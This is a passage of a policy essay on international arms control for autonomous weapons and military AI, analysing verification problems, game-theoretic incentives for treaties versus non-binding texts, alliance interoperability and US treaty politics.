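But the calculation assumes that every strike leaves a record. A drone without a glass box would leave none, and outsiders would first have to notice the strike and trace it to a state. A record may also be false from the start, such as when software chose the target and a soldier pressed the button for the camera. A hash can prove that nobody changed the record later, but not that the record was true. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to systematically study ways of cheating.

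The scheme also depends on the radio link. According to Small Wars Journal, drones that fly without a constant live link to a human have become fairly common in Ukraine. If an operator approved a target and jamming cut the link before the drone struck, the scheme could not show that the operator was in contact at the moment of the strike. If the treaty made an exception for such cases, a state could claim that an autonomous attack was an approved one whose link had been jammed. Drones that explode on impact also destroy their own recorders. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, but this also requires a link.

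Even complete and truthful records of a strike would not show that the human approval was sound. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tomahawk missile that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Citing a Military Times investigation, the paper gives the likely cause as outdated data in the Pentagon's Maven software, which still classified the site as a military compound, and says that humans deferred to the software. Records of such a strike would show human approval, but they could also reveal operators approving targets within seconds, which inspecting the weapon could not.

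Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes looking for other evidence on the battlefield, such as reaction times too short for a human and swarms too large for the available operators. Investigators could also examine wrecks. A drone with no means of receiving commands very probably acted autonomously, while a drone without a specialized AI chip probably could not have done so. Kallenborn acknowledges that these clues have limits, since a large group of drones may be following programmed GPS routes, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

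A case from Libya shows how hard it can be to establish whether a weapon acted autonomously. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defense industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. Even a drone's wreckage may not show whether it was operating autonomously.

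A more ambitious idea is to use a weapon's hardware to verify its software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states might one day prove to each other in this way that their drones require a human in the loop. If a chip could show at any time which program it was running, states could detect software changes made after an inspection. But no such mechanism is ready for use in weapons, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that even for data center chips, the mechanisms treaties need most are still in research and development.

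### Treaties without inspectors

States have often accepted binding rules without inspections. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has none, yet Gubrud and Altmann list it among the rules that states regularly respect, along with the bans on expanding bullets and on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Compliance with the protocol is not especially easy to check, because it allows blinding as a side effect of lasers designed for other military purposes, such as measuring the distance to a target. The rule therefore depends on what a laser is designed for, which makes it similar to a rule about what a drone's software does.

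Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They see the agreements without oversight as fragile, but their finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that states won't sign a treaty without verification. States also don't always use the inspection rights they have. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no state has ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another.

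Governments have almost stopped creating inspection systems. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. A government that insists on inspections for autonomous weapons is therefore asking for something few recent agreements contain.

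The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states will accept a binding ban on a whole class of weapons without inspections, but it also shows the risk. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly built a huge biological weapons program, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification protocol, arguing that it would put military and commercial secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats, which is almost exactly the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

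Whether a ban can survive without checking seems to depend on how much a state loses if others cheat. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so Soviet cheating did not leave it defenseless. Armies expected little from blinding lasers. Both treaties match the case in the numerical example where undetected cheating gains less. Many armies expect much more from autonomous weapons, especially where jamming makes remote control unreliable, so these precedents do not show that a strict ban on them would survive without checking.

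The gain from cheating might still be smaller than it looks. If autonomy is one setting in a drone's software, a state that had prepared its own software could respond to a rival's cheating within days or weeks, rather than the years it takes to build missiles. States could prepare this way only if the treaty banned the use of autonomous weapons but allowed their development. A ban on development, which Gubrud and Altmann want, would prevent that preparation. A ban on use alone would be safer for the parties but would leave all of them close to deploying the weapons.

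### Why the difficulty does not settle legal form

The inspector still couldn't tell the two drones apart if the same rule were in a political declaration. In the numerical example, legal form could matter only through the penalty. If a state loses more by breaking a treaty than by breaking a political promise, a state caught cheating on a treaty loses more than 30, and less detection is enough to deter it. The difficulty of checking, by itself, therefore slightly favors a treaty. Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't distinguish the two forms, since it counts any arrangement in which neither side arms or fights as a deal.

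The difficulty of verification helps explain why the limits are shallow or absent. Governments that cannot check a strict limit will hesitate to rely on it, whether or not it is binding, and will prefer rules under which each government supervises itself. Under the Political Declaration, for example, governments review their own systems and decide what to publish. Nuclear powers have nonetheless promised in joint statements to keep human control over nuclear launches, which is at least as hard to check as human approval of a drone strike. They presumably did so because none of them is much tempted to let a machine decide.

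The loss of the traceability requirement from the expert group's report also suggests that verification was not the main concern. Governments that wanted to check on each other would have had a reason to keep it, since any check after a strike depends on records of who ordered it. (The evidence isn't conclusive. The drafters may have had only a state's own investigations in mind, and a government that expects its rivals to falsify records would gain little from them.)

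The argument that rules should not be binding if they cannot be verified depends on a further claim, that treaties constrain some states more than others. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to the substance and "spirit" of agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles gives this some support, since the United States stayed in for five years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation in 2014. The support is limited, however, because the United States did eventually leave.

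## Unequal capability and unequal legal constraint

A treaty can set the same rules for everyone and still burden some governments far more than others. One reason is capability asymmetry, meaning that states differ in their ability to build and use the technology the treaty limits. A ban on autonomous drones weakens an army that has thousands of good ones but not an army that has none. Another reason, which might be called constraint asymmetry, is that states differ in how much a treaty restrains a government that wants to break it. That depends largely on domestic institutions, such as courts that hear claims against the army, newspapers that publish leaks, and military lawyers whose advice commanders have to take seriously.

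The European Convention on Human Rights once bound both Britain and Russia, but it restrained Britain much more than Russia. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated the convention by failing to investigate properly how several Iraqi civilians died during British operations in Basra, and British judges spent years dealing with the consequences. The court also ruled against Russia many times over killings in Chechnya. In 2015 Russia passed a law that let its Constitutional Court set such rulings aside, and in 2022 Russia ceased to be a party to the convention.

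### What the leader gives up

According to the capability argument, states ahead in a technology lose the most from limits on it, and states behind gain the most. Suppose one army's autonomous drones destroy 100 enemy vehicles a month and its rival's destroy 40. A ban that both obeyed would remove the first army's advantage of 60 vehicles a month, so that army has reason to resist the ban and its rival has reason to campaign for it. Something similar happened in 1899, when a peace conference in The Hague voted to ban bullets that expand in the body. Britain, which made such bullets at Dum Dum in India, voted against the ban and accepted it only in 1907.

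Two news agencies explained the result of the November 2026 conference similarly. Countries that have the technology are "reluctant to have their hands tied", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), an AFP report. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Express Tribune, describes the opponents as big arms producers like the United States, Russia and Israel.

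The overall numbers are weak evidence of the same pattern. About two thirds of the UN's members support a treaty in general. According to Automated Decision Research, only 13 of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's March 2026 session do, while eight do not and five have not declared a position. The comparison is rough because those 26 include Cuba and Panama as well as many states with advanced arms industries.

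States with a military lead don't always oppose limits. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let states that already had nuclear weapons keep them and barred other members from acquiring them. The proposed treaties on autonomous weapons would apply equally to all parties, so they offer the leading states no such advantage.

A leading military power could even gain from a ban on autonomous weapons that applied equally to all states. If a few cheap drones can disable a warship, the country with the most warships has a lot to fear from them. The American government has drawn the opposite conclusion. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises that the United States will dominate autonomous weapons.

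### Seven hard cases

The capability argument easily explains the positions of the United States, Russia and Israel, which have the technology and oppose a treaty, and of Panama, which has little of it and wants one. Seven other states are a better test, and whether they fit the argument depends on what "ahead" means, since a state may be able to build advanced weapons and still be behind the rival it is most likely to fight.

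China is clearly capable in military AI. Hiebert cites researchers at Georgetown University who analyzed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022 and found prototypes of AI that can pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and that can identify and strike targets. China's formal support for a ban seems at odds with these programs, but its definition would exclude nearly every real weapon. Just Security expects China to be cautious about anything that would constrain its current military advantages. The capability argument makes no clear prediction when China is compared with the United States, because China is ahead in some areas and behind in others.

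South Korea and Türkiye fit this explanation best. South Korea has a large arms industry and faces a technologically weaker North Korea. It has focused on non-binding texts, hosting the 2024 REAIM summit and co-sponsoring the UN resolutions on military AI. Türkiye exports armed drones to dozens of countries and makes the Kargu-2. It abstained in 2023 when the General Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on autonomous weapons. In the expert group's final week, Türkiye's delegate called the agreed elements "a solid basis" for further work, according to the United Nations transcript, but left the Review Conference to decide the next mandate.

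Pakistan and India show why the choice of rival matters. If capability alone determined a state's position, Pakistan, which builds armed drones, would hesitate to support a ban. But it wants one, and a ban would protect it from India, whose military budget is several times larger. India opposes starting negotiations now. Because it is ahead of Pakistan and behind China, the argument can be made to fit India's position after the fact by choosing which rival counts.

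Ukraine and Poland are the least certain cases. Ukraine builds millions of drones, and KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* reports that it has used semi-autonomous ones. Russia has deployed some 3,000 Veter drones, which can find and attack targets autonomously. Ukraine depends so much on drones that it should be wary of limits, and it did not sign the 2025 paper supporting negotiations. But the agencies' reports of the November conference name the United States, Russia and Israel as the opponents, not Ukraine. Poland makes loitering munitions, but Russia, its main potential enemy, has far more. By the capability argument, Poland should therefore be campaigning for a ban, but it did not sign the 2025 paper either.

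| State | Position | Judged by what it can build | Judged against its main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | supports a ban that covers almost nothing | fits | no clear prediction |
| South Korea | prefers non-binding texts | fits | fits |
| Türkiye | avoids committing itself | fits | fits |
| India | opposes negotiations now | fits | depends on the rival |
| Pakistan | wants a ban | does not fit | fits |
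| Ukraine | unclear, stayed off the 2025 paper | unclear | no clear prediction |
| Poland | unclear, stayed off the 2025 paper | unclear | does not fit |

Four of the seven states fit if capability means what a state can build, and three fit if it means being ahead of its main rival. Only South Korea and Türkiye fit on both measures. Some states outside the seven are counterexamples. Stop Killer Robots notes that some backers of the 2025 paper have a declared military interest in autonomous weapons. France and Germany, which both have large arms industries, signed the paper. Capability therefore seems to explain why the most determined opponents are powerful, but it does not reliably predict what a capable state will do.

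### A treaty that only one side obeys

The constraint argument starts from a different worry, that a treaty would constrain a government that keeps its word but not its rival. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two rival states each decide whether to arm with autonomous weapons or to restrain themselves. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both arm, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage and both have paid for the weapons. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

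Without an agreement, each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, arming brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the rival arms, arming brings 2 instead of 1. So both arm and get 2, although mutual restraint would give each of them 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement changes the game by reducing the payoff from arming. Suppose breaking a treaty reduces the payoff by 2 for a constrained state, one whose courts, press and lawyers hold it to its treaties, and by 0.5 for an unconstrained state. Breaking a non-binding text reduces the payoff by 0.5 for either kind of state.

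A treaty works if both states are legally constrained. Arming against a rival that shows restraint now yields 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from restraint. Arming against an armed rival yields 2 − 2 = 0, which is less than the 1 from restraint. Each state therefore chooses restraint whatever the other does, and each gets 3.

An unconstrained rival gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 by breaking the treaty and 3 by keeping it, so it arms. The constrained state still obeys, because it gets 1 by obeying and would get 0 by breaking the treaty in response. Before penalties, 1 is the lowest payoff in the game.

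A non-binding text with the same limits restrains neither state. After losing 0.5 for breaking its promise, a state that arms gets 3.5 if its rival restrains itself and 1.5 if its rival arms. A state that restrains itself gets only 3 and 1 in the same two cases. So both arm, and each ends with 1.5.

| Situation | What the states do | Constrained state gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, both constrained | both restrain | 3 | 3 |
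| No agreement | both arm | 2 | 2 |
| Non-binding text with real limits | both arm and break their promise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Treaty, rival unconstrained | only the constrained state restrains | 1 | 3.5 |

A constrained state that faces an unconstrained rival therefore prefers no text to a demanding non-binding text, and prefers a demanding non-binding text to a treaty. It has a reason to sign a non-binding text mainly when the text asks little. If the text asks only for what its army already does, the state has no promise to break, is as well off as with no text, and perhaps gains some goodwill. The Political Declaration of 2023 was such a text for the United States, which modeled it largely on its own policy.

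A constrained state that is unsure about its rival might still take the risk of a treaty. If *r* is the probability that the rival will obey, the treaty is worth 3*r* + 1(1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*, which is more than 2 once *r* exceeds one half. So the state does not need to be certain that its rival will comply, only to think it more likely than not. (Poor detection lowers this probability, because a rival that expects to escape notice pays little for cheating.)

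The worst result need not last either, because a state can leave a treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it. In terms of the game, they went from 1 back to 2. This history may help explain why Poland and the Baltic states hesitate over a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, although Finland, with the same history, supports negotiations. A protocol under the CCW would also be harder to leave in an emergency, because the convention limits withdrawal during a war.

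Hiebert recommends that middle powers go ahead with a code of conduct and an accountability framework without the great powers. That would suit New Zealand, which is unlikely to fight an unconstrained rival alone, but it could mean that Poland restrains itself while Russia arms.

### What the game gets wrong

The game predicts Russia's behavior badly. An unconstrained state gets a payoff of 3.5 from a treaty that its rival obeys and 2 without one, so Russia should want a treaty that constrains Western armies. But it has opposed one more persistently than any other state. Russia may not believe that its opponents would obey, and Ukraine could hardly give up a weapon it needed to survive. Or Russia may value its own freedom more than any limit on others. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who told the UN in 2023 that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were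 "somewhat different".

The game also does not easily explain the position of the states that want a treaty most. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand have independent courts and a free press, so a treaty would bind them more tightly than it would bind Russia. The constraint argument implies that they should be wary of one. They probably want it anyway because they expect to gain little from autonomous weapons, or because allies would do much of the fighting. Norway is harder to explain, because it borders Russia and takes its legal duties seriously but still wants to negotiate. Legal constraint therefore seems to discourage a government from supporting a treaty only when that government also expects to need the weapons.

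It is also uncertain whether the United States still counts as a constrained state. Courts have never been the main way of holding the country to its treaties. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that American courts cannot enforce some treaty obligations until Congress passes a law to implement them. Military lawyers, congressional committees and the press matter more. In February 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. That September he promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". His statement doesn't show that the government would break a treaty the Senate had approved, but it makes it harder to argue that the United States must avoid treaties because it alone would obey them.

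If the United States and its rival are both unconstrained, a treaty would work no better than a non-binding text. Both states would break it and get 1.5, so both would prefer having no agreement, which gives each of them 2. This version fits American and Russian behavior in 2026 better than the version with one honest state, because neither government wanted a treaty and neither endorsed a new multilateral text. It also means that neither state has the honorable reason for refusing a treaty, which is that it would comply while its rival cheated.

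### A Coruña and the prisoner's dilemma

The A Coruña summit, where a more concrete text won fewer endorsements, seems at first to confirm what the game predicts. In an article that Hayadan summarizes in *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, the legal scholar Mark Tsagas argues that governments hold back for fear that accepting restrictions will help enemies who behave less responsibly.

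The game fits this case less well than it seems to, because the text's many exceptions made it almost impossible to break. In the game, a state loses nothing by signing such a text, so the game does not explain why the United States refused. It might explain why smaller states hesitated, if they expected later texts to turn these measures into firmer commitments.

With these numbers, a state is also only 0.5 worse off with a non-binding text that both sides break than with no text. A government would still sign if it expected signing to bring more than that in influence over the wording or an ally's goodwill.

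Dutch defense minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, but still concluded that governments needed both to develop the technology quickly and to keep working on its responsible use. "Russia and China are moving very fast," he told Reuters in the report that Dawn published. His description covers the fear of restraining alone but omits the other half of a prisoner's dilemma, that a state would also want to arm when it was sure that its rival would not.

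### When reassurance is enough

Without that temptation, the two states face an assurance problem, in which each prefers to restrain if the other does but neither wants to restrain alone. For example, arming alone might bring 2.5 instead of 4 if the weapons were unreliable and could hit their own side or start a war by accident. A state would then get 3 from restraint and 2.5 from arming if its rival restrains, but 1 from restraint and 2 from arming if its rival arms. Both states may therefore restrain or both may arm, and either outcome is stable.

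Each state's choice then depends on how likely it thinks the other is to show restraint. If that probability is *q*, restraint is worth 1 + 2*q* and arming is worth 2 + 0.5*q*, so restraint is the better choice when *q* exceeds two thirds. If a non-binding text lowers the value of arming by 0.5 through lost trust, arming is worth 1.5 + 0.5*q*, and restraint becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds one third.

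So a non-binding text may be enough in an assurance problem. It lowers the confidence that each state needs, and signing may raise the confidence it has. A treaty would add little, because neither state wants to cheat on a rival that complies. Supporters of non-binding texts can argue that military AI is a problem of this kind. Tsagas offers some indirect evidence when he says that the American and Chinese refusals to sign in A Coruña reinforced other countries' hesitation. Whether others sign should matter a great deal to a government in an assurance problem, but hardly at all in a pure prisoner's dilemma, where it would arm in any case.

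Nuclear launch decisions are probably an assurance problem. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A government gains little by letting such a system decide alone whether to launch, even if its rival keeps humans in charge. The United States and China were able to promise human control in a single sentence in Lima. Testing standards and channels for reporting incidents are probably similar, because an army benefits from reliable systems whatever its rivals do.

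Unlike drones that need a human command, drones that choose their own targets can complete an attack after jamming cuts the link to their operators. An army that had them would have a large advantage over one that did not, which creates the temptation to defect found in a prisoner's dilemma. The assurance argument is therefore strongest for the uses of military AI that non-binding texts already cover, and weakest for the autonomous weapons that states dispute in Geneva.

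A signature alone does not show why a state signed. A state might sign a promise about nuclear launches because it trusts the promise to reassure its rival, or because the promise requires nothing it would not do anyway. A state that had signed for reassurance would probably reconsider its own restraint if it found that its rival had broken the promise, while a state that never wanted the technology would carry on as before. No government has publicly accused another of breaking the Lima promise, so nobody has seen how a state would respond.

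### Promises a government may have to break

In the arguments so far, a treaty fails only when one state is less trustworthy than the other. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman, 2003) explains why even equally trustworthy states may avoid binding promises. It begins with the puzzle that private parties nearly always make complicated deals enforceable, while governments often choose a form that makes their promises less credible.

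Guzman explains why states may choose non-binding agreements by looking at what happens after a breach. A builder who breaks a contract pays damages to the client. A state that breaks an agreement mostly loses reputation, and nobody receives what it loses. In Guzman's example, if Russia broke an arms agreement with the United States, other countries would trust Russia less, but the United States would gain almost nothing to make up for the breach. A binding agreement is less likely to be breached, but a breach is more wasteful when it happens.

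Guzman's numerical example concerns a clause that sends disputes to a tribunal, but he applies the same reasoning to the choice between a treaty and a non-binding text. Two states each gain 5 if they keep an agreement and nothing if they both break it. Without the clause, they keep it half the time, so it is worth 2.5 to each. With the clause, each state also loses 2 in reputation if they break the agreement. If the clause raises compliance to 60 percent, the agreement is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 to each, and at 70 percent it is worth 2.9. The states are better off with the clause only if it raises compliance above about 64 percent.

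The same logic can weaken the content of an agreement. In another of Guzman's examples, the best terms are worth 100 to the two states together, but a 50 percent chance of a breach that would reduce this by 30 lowers the expected value to 85. Weaker terms are worth 95, but if they cut the chance of a breach to 10 percent, their expected value is 92, so the states choose them. This resembles what happened in Geneva, where the drafts lost their specific requirements while states were still arguing about the legal form. Governments afraid of breaking a promise can therefore make it non-binding or sign a treaty that requires very little.

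Guzman also rejects the popular explanation that states choose non-binding texts for their flexibility. A government wants flexibility for itself but not for its rival, and a non-binding text gives it to both. Because penalties under international law are weak, treaties rarely constrain states too much anyway. Guzman accepts that domestic law and politics are part of the explanation.

His main argument applies less well to arms control than to trade or pollution. It assumes that states choose the terms that are best for them jointly, so a loss to one counts as a loss to the group. Military rivals may be glad to see each other lose reputation, in which case the penalty for a breach is not a pure loss. A simpler version avoids this objection because it assumes only self-interest. A government that thinks it may have to break a promise in a war will want the promise that is least damaging for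 it to break.

In his draft, Guzman predicts that binding agreements, tribunals and monitoring should be more common where the stakes are low and a breach is unlikely. Autonomous weapons are close to the opposite case, since the stakes are high and a country fighting for survival would be tempted to break almost any limit. Under his theory, it is not surprising that states have produced only non-binding texts on military AI.

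But the theory may also predict non-binding agreements in cases where states chose treaties. Governments have accepted binding limits on chemical weapons and on American and Soviet missiles, where the stakes were at least as high. In *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?*, his 2008 reply to the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, Guzman later acknowledged that he had no satisfying explanation for why states so often prefer treaties.

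## Allies, parliaments and changes of government

Alliances and domestic politics might explain why Germany wants to start negotiating on autonomous weapons while Britain holds back, and why the United States endorsed non-binding principles for military AI in 2024 and declined them in 2026. Military strength does not explain either difference.

### Fighting beside a state outside the treaty

If Britain joined a treaty banning some autonomous weapons and the United States did not, British officers in a joint headquarters might pass coordinates to American drones of a banned type. Arms treaties often forbid members to help anyone do what the treaty prohibits, so this routine work could break the law.

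States faced this problem when they negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Article 1 forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans. According to the ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, several governments feared that this would hamper joint operations with countries that stayed outside the treaty. The United States took no part in the negotiations, but leaked diplomatic cables described in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2011) show that it worked hard to influence the terms on interoperability, the ability of armed forces to operate together.

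Article 21(3) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets parties cooperate and fight alongside non-parties that might use cluster munitions. Under Article 21(4), a party still may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons, or expressly ask for them when it alone controls the choice of munitions. A British officer can therefore plan an attack with Americans who might fire cluster shells, but cannot ask for them when Britain alone controls the choice of munitions. Parties must also encourage other states to join the treaty and try to discourage them from using the weapons. The ICRC argues that these duties and the permission to cooperate should be read together.

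Governments and campaigners still disagree about what the article permits. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* argues that the ban on assistance still applies in full and that the third paragraph only confirms that taking part in a joint operation is legal. The United States told Afghanistan in December 2008 that the article also covers moving cluster munitions through a party's territory and storing them there. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that in 2021 a few parties opposed a statement condemning all use of the weapons, because they thought it incompatible with the third paragraph. Finabel (2023), a European organization that promotes cooperation between armies, considers the clause necessary for NATO but accepts that it arguably makes the treaty less effective.

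The clause seems to have protected military cooperation. Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention* records a June 2025 statement in the House of Lords that British forces had operated effectively with all their allies, including in combat, since the treaty took effect in 2010. That was a fairly easy test, however, because the United States had almost stopped using cluster munitions after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

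A similar clause for autonomous weapons would face a harder problem. In September 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, according to a report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). American forces may soon use such weapons routinely. An army can keep cluster shells out of its own depots, but autonomous drones may rely on radar tracks and target data that allies share. Under Human Rights Watch's reading, sharing a radar track that guides a banned drone to its target might count as assistance, while the American reading would probably allow it. Negotiators would have to decide which data allies may share, which is difficult but no reason to give up on a treaty.

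Interoperability gives states a reason to prefer a non-binding text to a treaty with the same content. Parties to the cluster munitions treaty must make violations a crime, so Britain's 2010 law makes it a crime to assist with banned acts and gives soldiers in joint operations a defense. A non-binding text creates no such liability, so allies who endorse one don't need an exception.

### Five cautious allies

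The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Poland rely on the United States for their defense, and none of them has pushed for treaty negotiations. But many other American allies have. Bruun and colleagues list the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in a September 2025 statement. Of these, 17 belong to NATO, slightly more than half of the alliance. They include Germany and Italy, which host large American bases. In Asia, the Philippines relies on the United States for protection against China, yet in 2023 it was one of fourteen sponsors of a draft protocol on autonomous weapons. Thailand, also an American ally, endorsed the 2025 statement as an observer.

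| Ally | Cluster munitions treaty | Position on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | party | did not join the 50 states that sought a negotiating mandate in October 2026 |
| Japan | party | wants rules that can win consensus |
| Australia | party | proposed articles based on existing law |
| South Korea | not a party | has focused on non-binding texts |
| Poland | not a party | abstained on the 2025 UN resolution |
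| Germany | party | supports negotiations, legal form open |
| Italy | party | supports negotiations |
| Finland | not a party | supports negotiations |
| Philippines | party | sponsored a draft protocol |

Britain, Japan and Australia have joined a weapons ban that the United States rejects, so relying on Washington does not stop them from joining one. Britain says existing law is a sufficient basis for regulating autonomous weapons, and Australia interprets that law much as the United States does.

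South Korea and Poland stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty even though Article 21 would have let them fight alongside American forces. Each has a hostile army across a land border. Lithuania, in a similar position, left the treaty in March 2025. Fear of a neighbor explains these three cases better than fear of disrupting an alliance. However, Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any NATO member, supports negotiations on autonomous weapons.

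The five allies did not follow the United States when it also turned against non-binding and exploratory work. South Korea sponsored the 2025 UN resolution on military AI, and Britain, Australia and Poland co-sponsored it, although the United States voted against it. The United States was the only NATO member to vote against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, and Poland and Türkiye were the only members to abstain. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia also endorsed the A Coruña text, which the United States did not.

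Despite these votes, alliances could still influence whether states support a treaty. The A Coruña text mostly asked for practices that the American military already had, such as testing and training, so allies that signed it created no conflict with American forces. A treaty that banned weapons the United States uses could create one.

Other NATO members may back negotiations partly because they give up little by doing so while the legal form is undecided. Their preferred rules would also leave armies considerable freedom. In August 2025 eleven NATO members, including France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, submitted a paper that Bruun and colleagues cite for the view that the human involvement the law requires depends on the context. Some of these governments also face domestic political pressure. Germany's coalition agreements of 2018 and 2021 promised to work for an international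 ban on weapons entirely beyond human control, and Belgium's parliament called for a ban in 2018.

### A coalition on the drafter's terms

A leading state can build a coalition around a non-binding text. That state writes the first draft, chooses which governments to consult and doesn't need its rivals' consent. If enough states endorse the text, other governments may come to treat it as the standard for responsible conduct and see the drafter's rivals as irresponsible if they fall short of it.

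Many early endorsers of the US-led Political Declaration were American allies. The partners gained some influence over the wording, while the United States gained supporters for rules it already followed.

It is harder to show that the United States meant the Declaration to prevent a treaty. It did oppose a treaty at the time, and a government with a respectable set of principles can more easily argue that new law is unnecessary. But it also voted for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, which kept the subject under discussion outside Geneva. And it would have written much the same text if it sincerely thought its testing and training rules were worth copying.

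At the UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026, Russia described the REAIM summits as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose "ready-made solutions" on others, according to Just Security. The complaint would apply more strongly to the Political Declaration, which the United States led, than to REAIM, a Dutch and South Korean initiative that Washington didn't control.

The complaint has some merit. Russia could not help draft the REAIM texts because the organizers had not invited it. Other governments also worry about initiatives outside the UN. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI noted the view that they could fragment the discussion and undermine more inclusive efforts.

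But "impose" is too strong a word, because a state that does not endorse a non-binding text has no obligations under it. Russia also voted against the resolution on military AI in the General Assembly, where it could take part like any other member. It wants talks that include all the major powers and require consensus, which would give it a veto.

The United States now makes a similar objection to the UN. It repeated its warning about centralized control to justify its vote against the 2025 resolution on military AI, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Russia both seem more comfortable with rules that they draft or can block. Just Security suggests that the sponsors of a new UN process could attract them by requiring consensus for any outcome. That might persuade both to take part, but any state could then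 block an outcome, as in the Geneva talks.

### Two thirds of the Senate

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. When all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so nearly every treaty needs votes from both parties. In 2012 the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, which drew heavily on American law, fell five votes short in the Senate, with 61 in favor and 38 against. A treaty can therefore fail even when US law already covers most of what it would require.

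Presidents now send the Senate far fewer treaties. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) gives averages of about 23 a year under Bill Clinton, 12 under George W. Bush and 5 under Barack Obama. Donald Trump submitted five in total in the first three and a half years of his first term. When members of Congress asked why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". He was exaggerating, since in 2022 the Senate approved an amendment to the Montreal Protocol and the entry of Finland and Sweden into NATO.

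A president can make some binding agreements without the Senate, but most lawyers think a president acting alone can do so only on certain subjects. The executive branch maintains that it can make non-binding agreements on almost anything. A few words can determine whether an agreement is binding. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that the State Department usually approves non-binding texts by email, sometimes asking the agency to replace "shall" with "intend to".

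Bradley and colleagues collected more than 3,000 American non-binding agreements from about three decades, partly through freedom of information requests to more than twenty agencies. In their data, which allow a comparison with binding agreements up to 2016, non-binding agreements were beginning to outnumber binding ones. The real number must be higher, because the Defense Department identified about 6,000 documents in response to their request but had released only several hundred. One government lawyer said that the department concludes "many hundreds" each year. The duty to report significant non-binding texts to Congress dates only from 2023 and does not cover those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

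Most of the agreements in the collection concern technical cooperation, such as information-sharing between financial regulators, so they are weak evidence about limits on weapons. But they show that American presidents have an easy alternative to treaties and use it often. The Biden administration wanted an agreement on military AI, and a non-binding declaration let it avoid a fight in the Senate.

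The Senate explains much less of American opposition to a treaty. The United States could let other states negotiate a protocol and never submit it to the Senate, as it has done with other treaties. The Senate has also approved weapons protocols under the CCW, including the one on blinding lasers. That vote came in 2008, thirteen years after states adopted the protocol, but it was uncontroversial.

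Parliamentary hurdles do not predict other countries' positions either. Austria and Norway need their parliaments' approval for important treaties, yet both want to negotiate one. Russia's parliament would be very unlikely to refuse a treaty that its president wanted, but Russia is the most persistent opponent. A government can also use non-binding texts for most of its business and still want a treaty on weapons. A Mexican scholar told Bradley and colleagues that 70 percent of the agreements now submitted to the country's foreign ministry for review are non-binding, yet Mexico is one of the seven states that proposed negotiating a protocol in October 2026.

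### What changed in 2025

A president who makes a non-binding promise cannot commit the next one. Secretary of State Robert Lansing told senators that the agreement he had made with Japan in 1917 had no binding force and merely declared American policy for "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue". Likewise, the administration that took office in January 2025 was not committed to its predecessor's non-binding promises on military AI.

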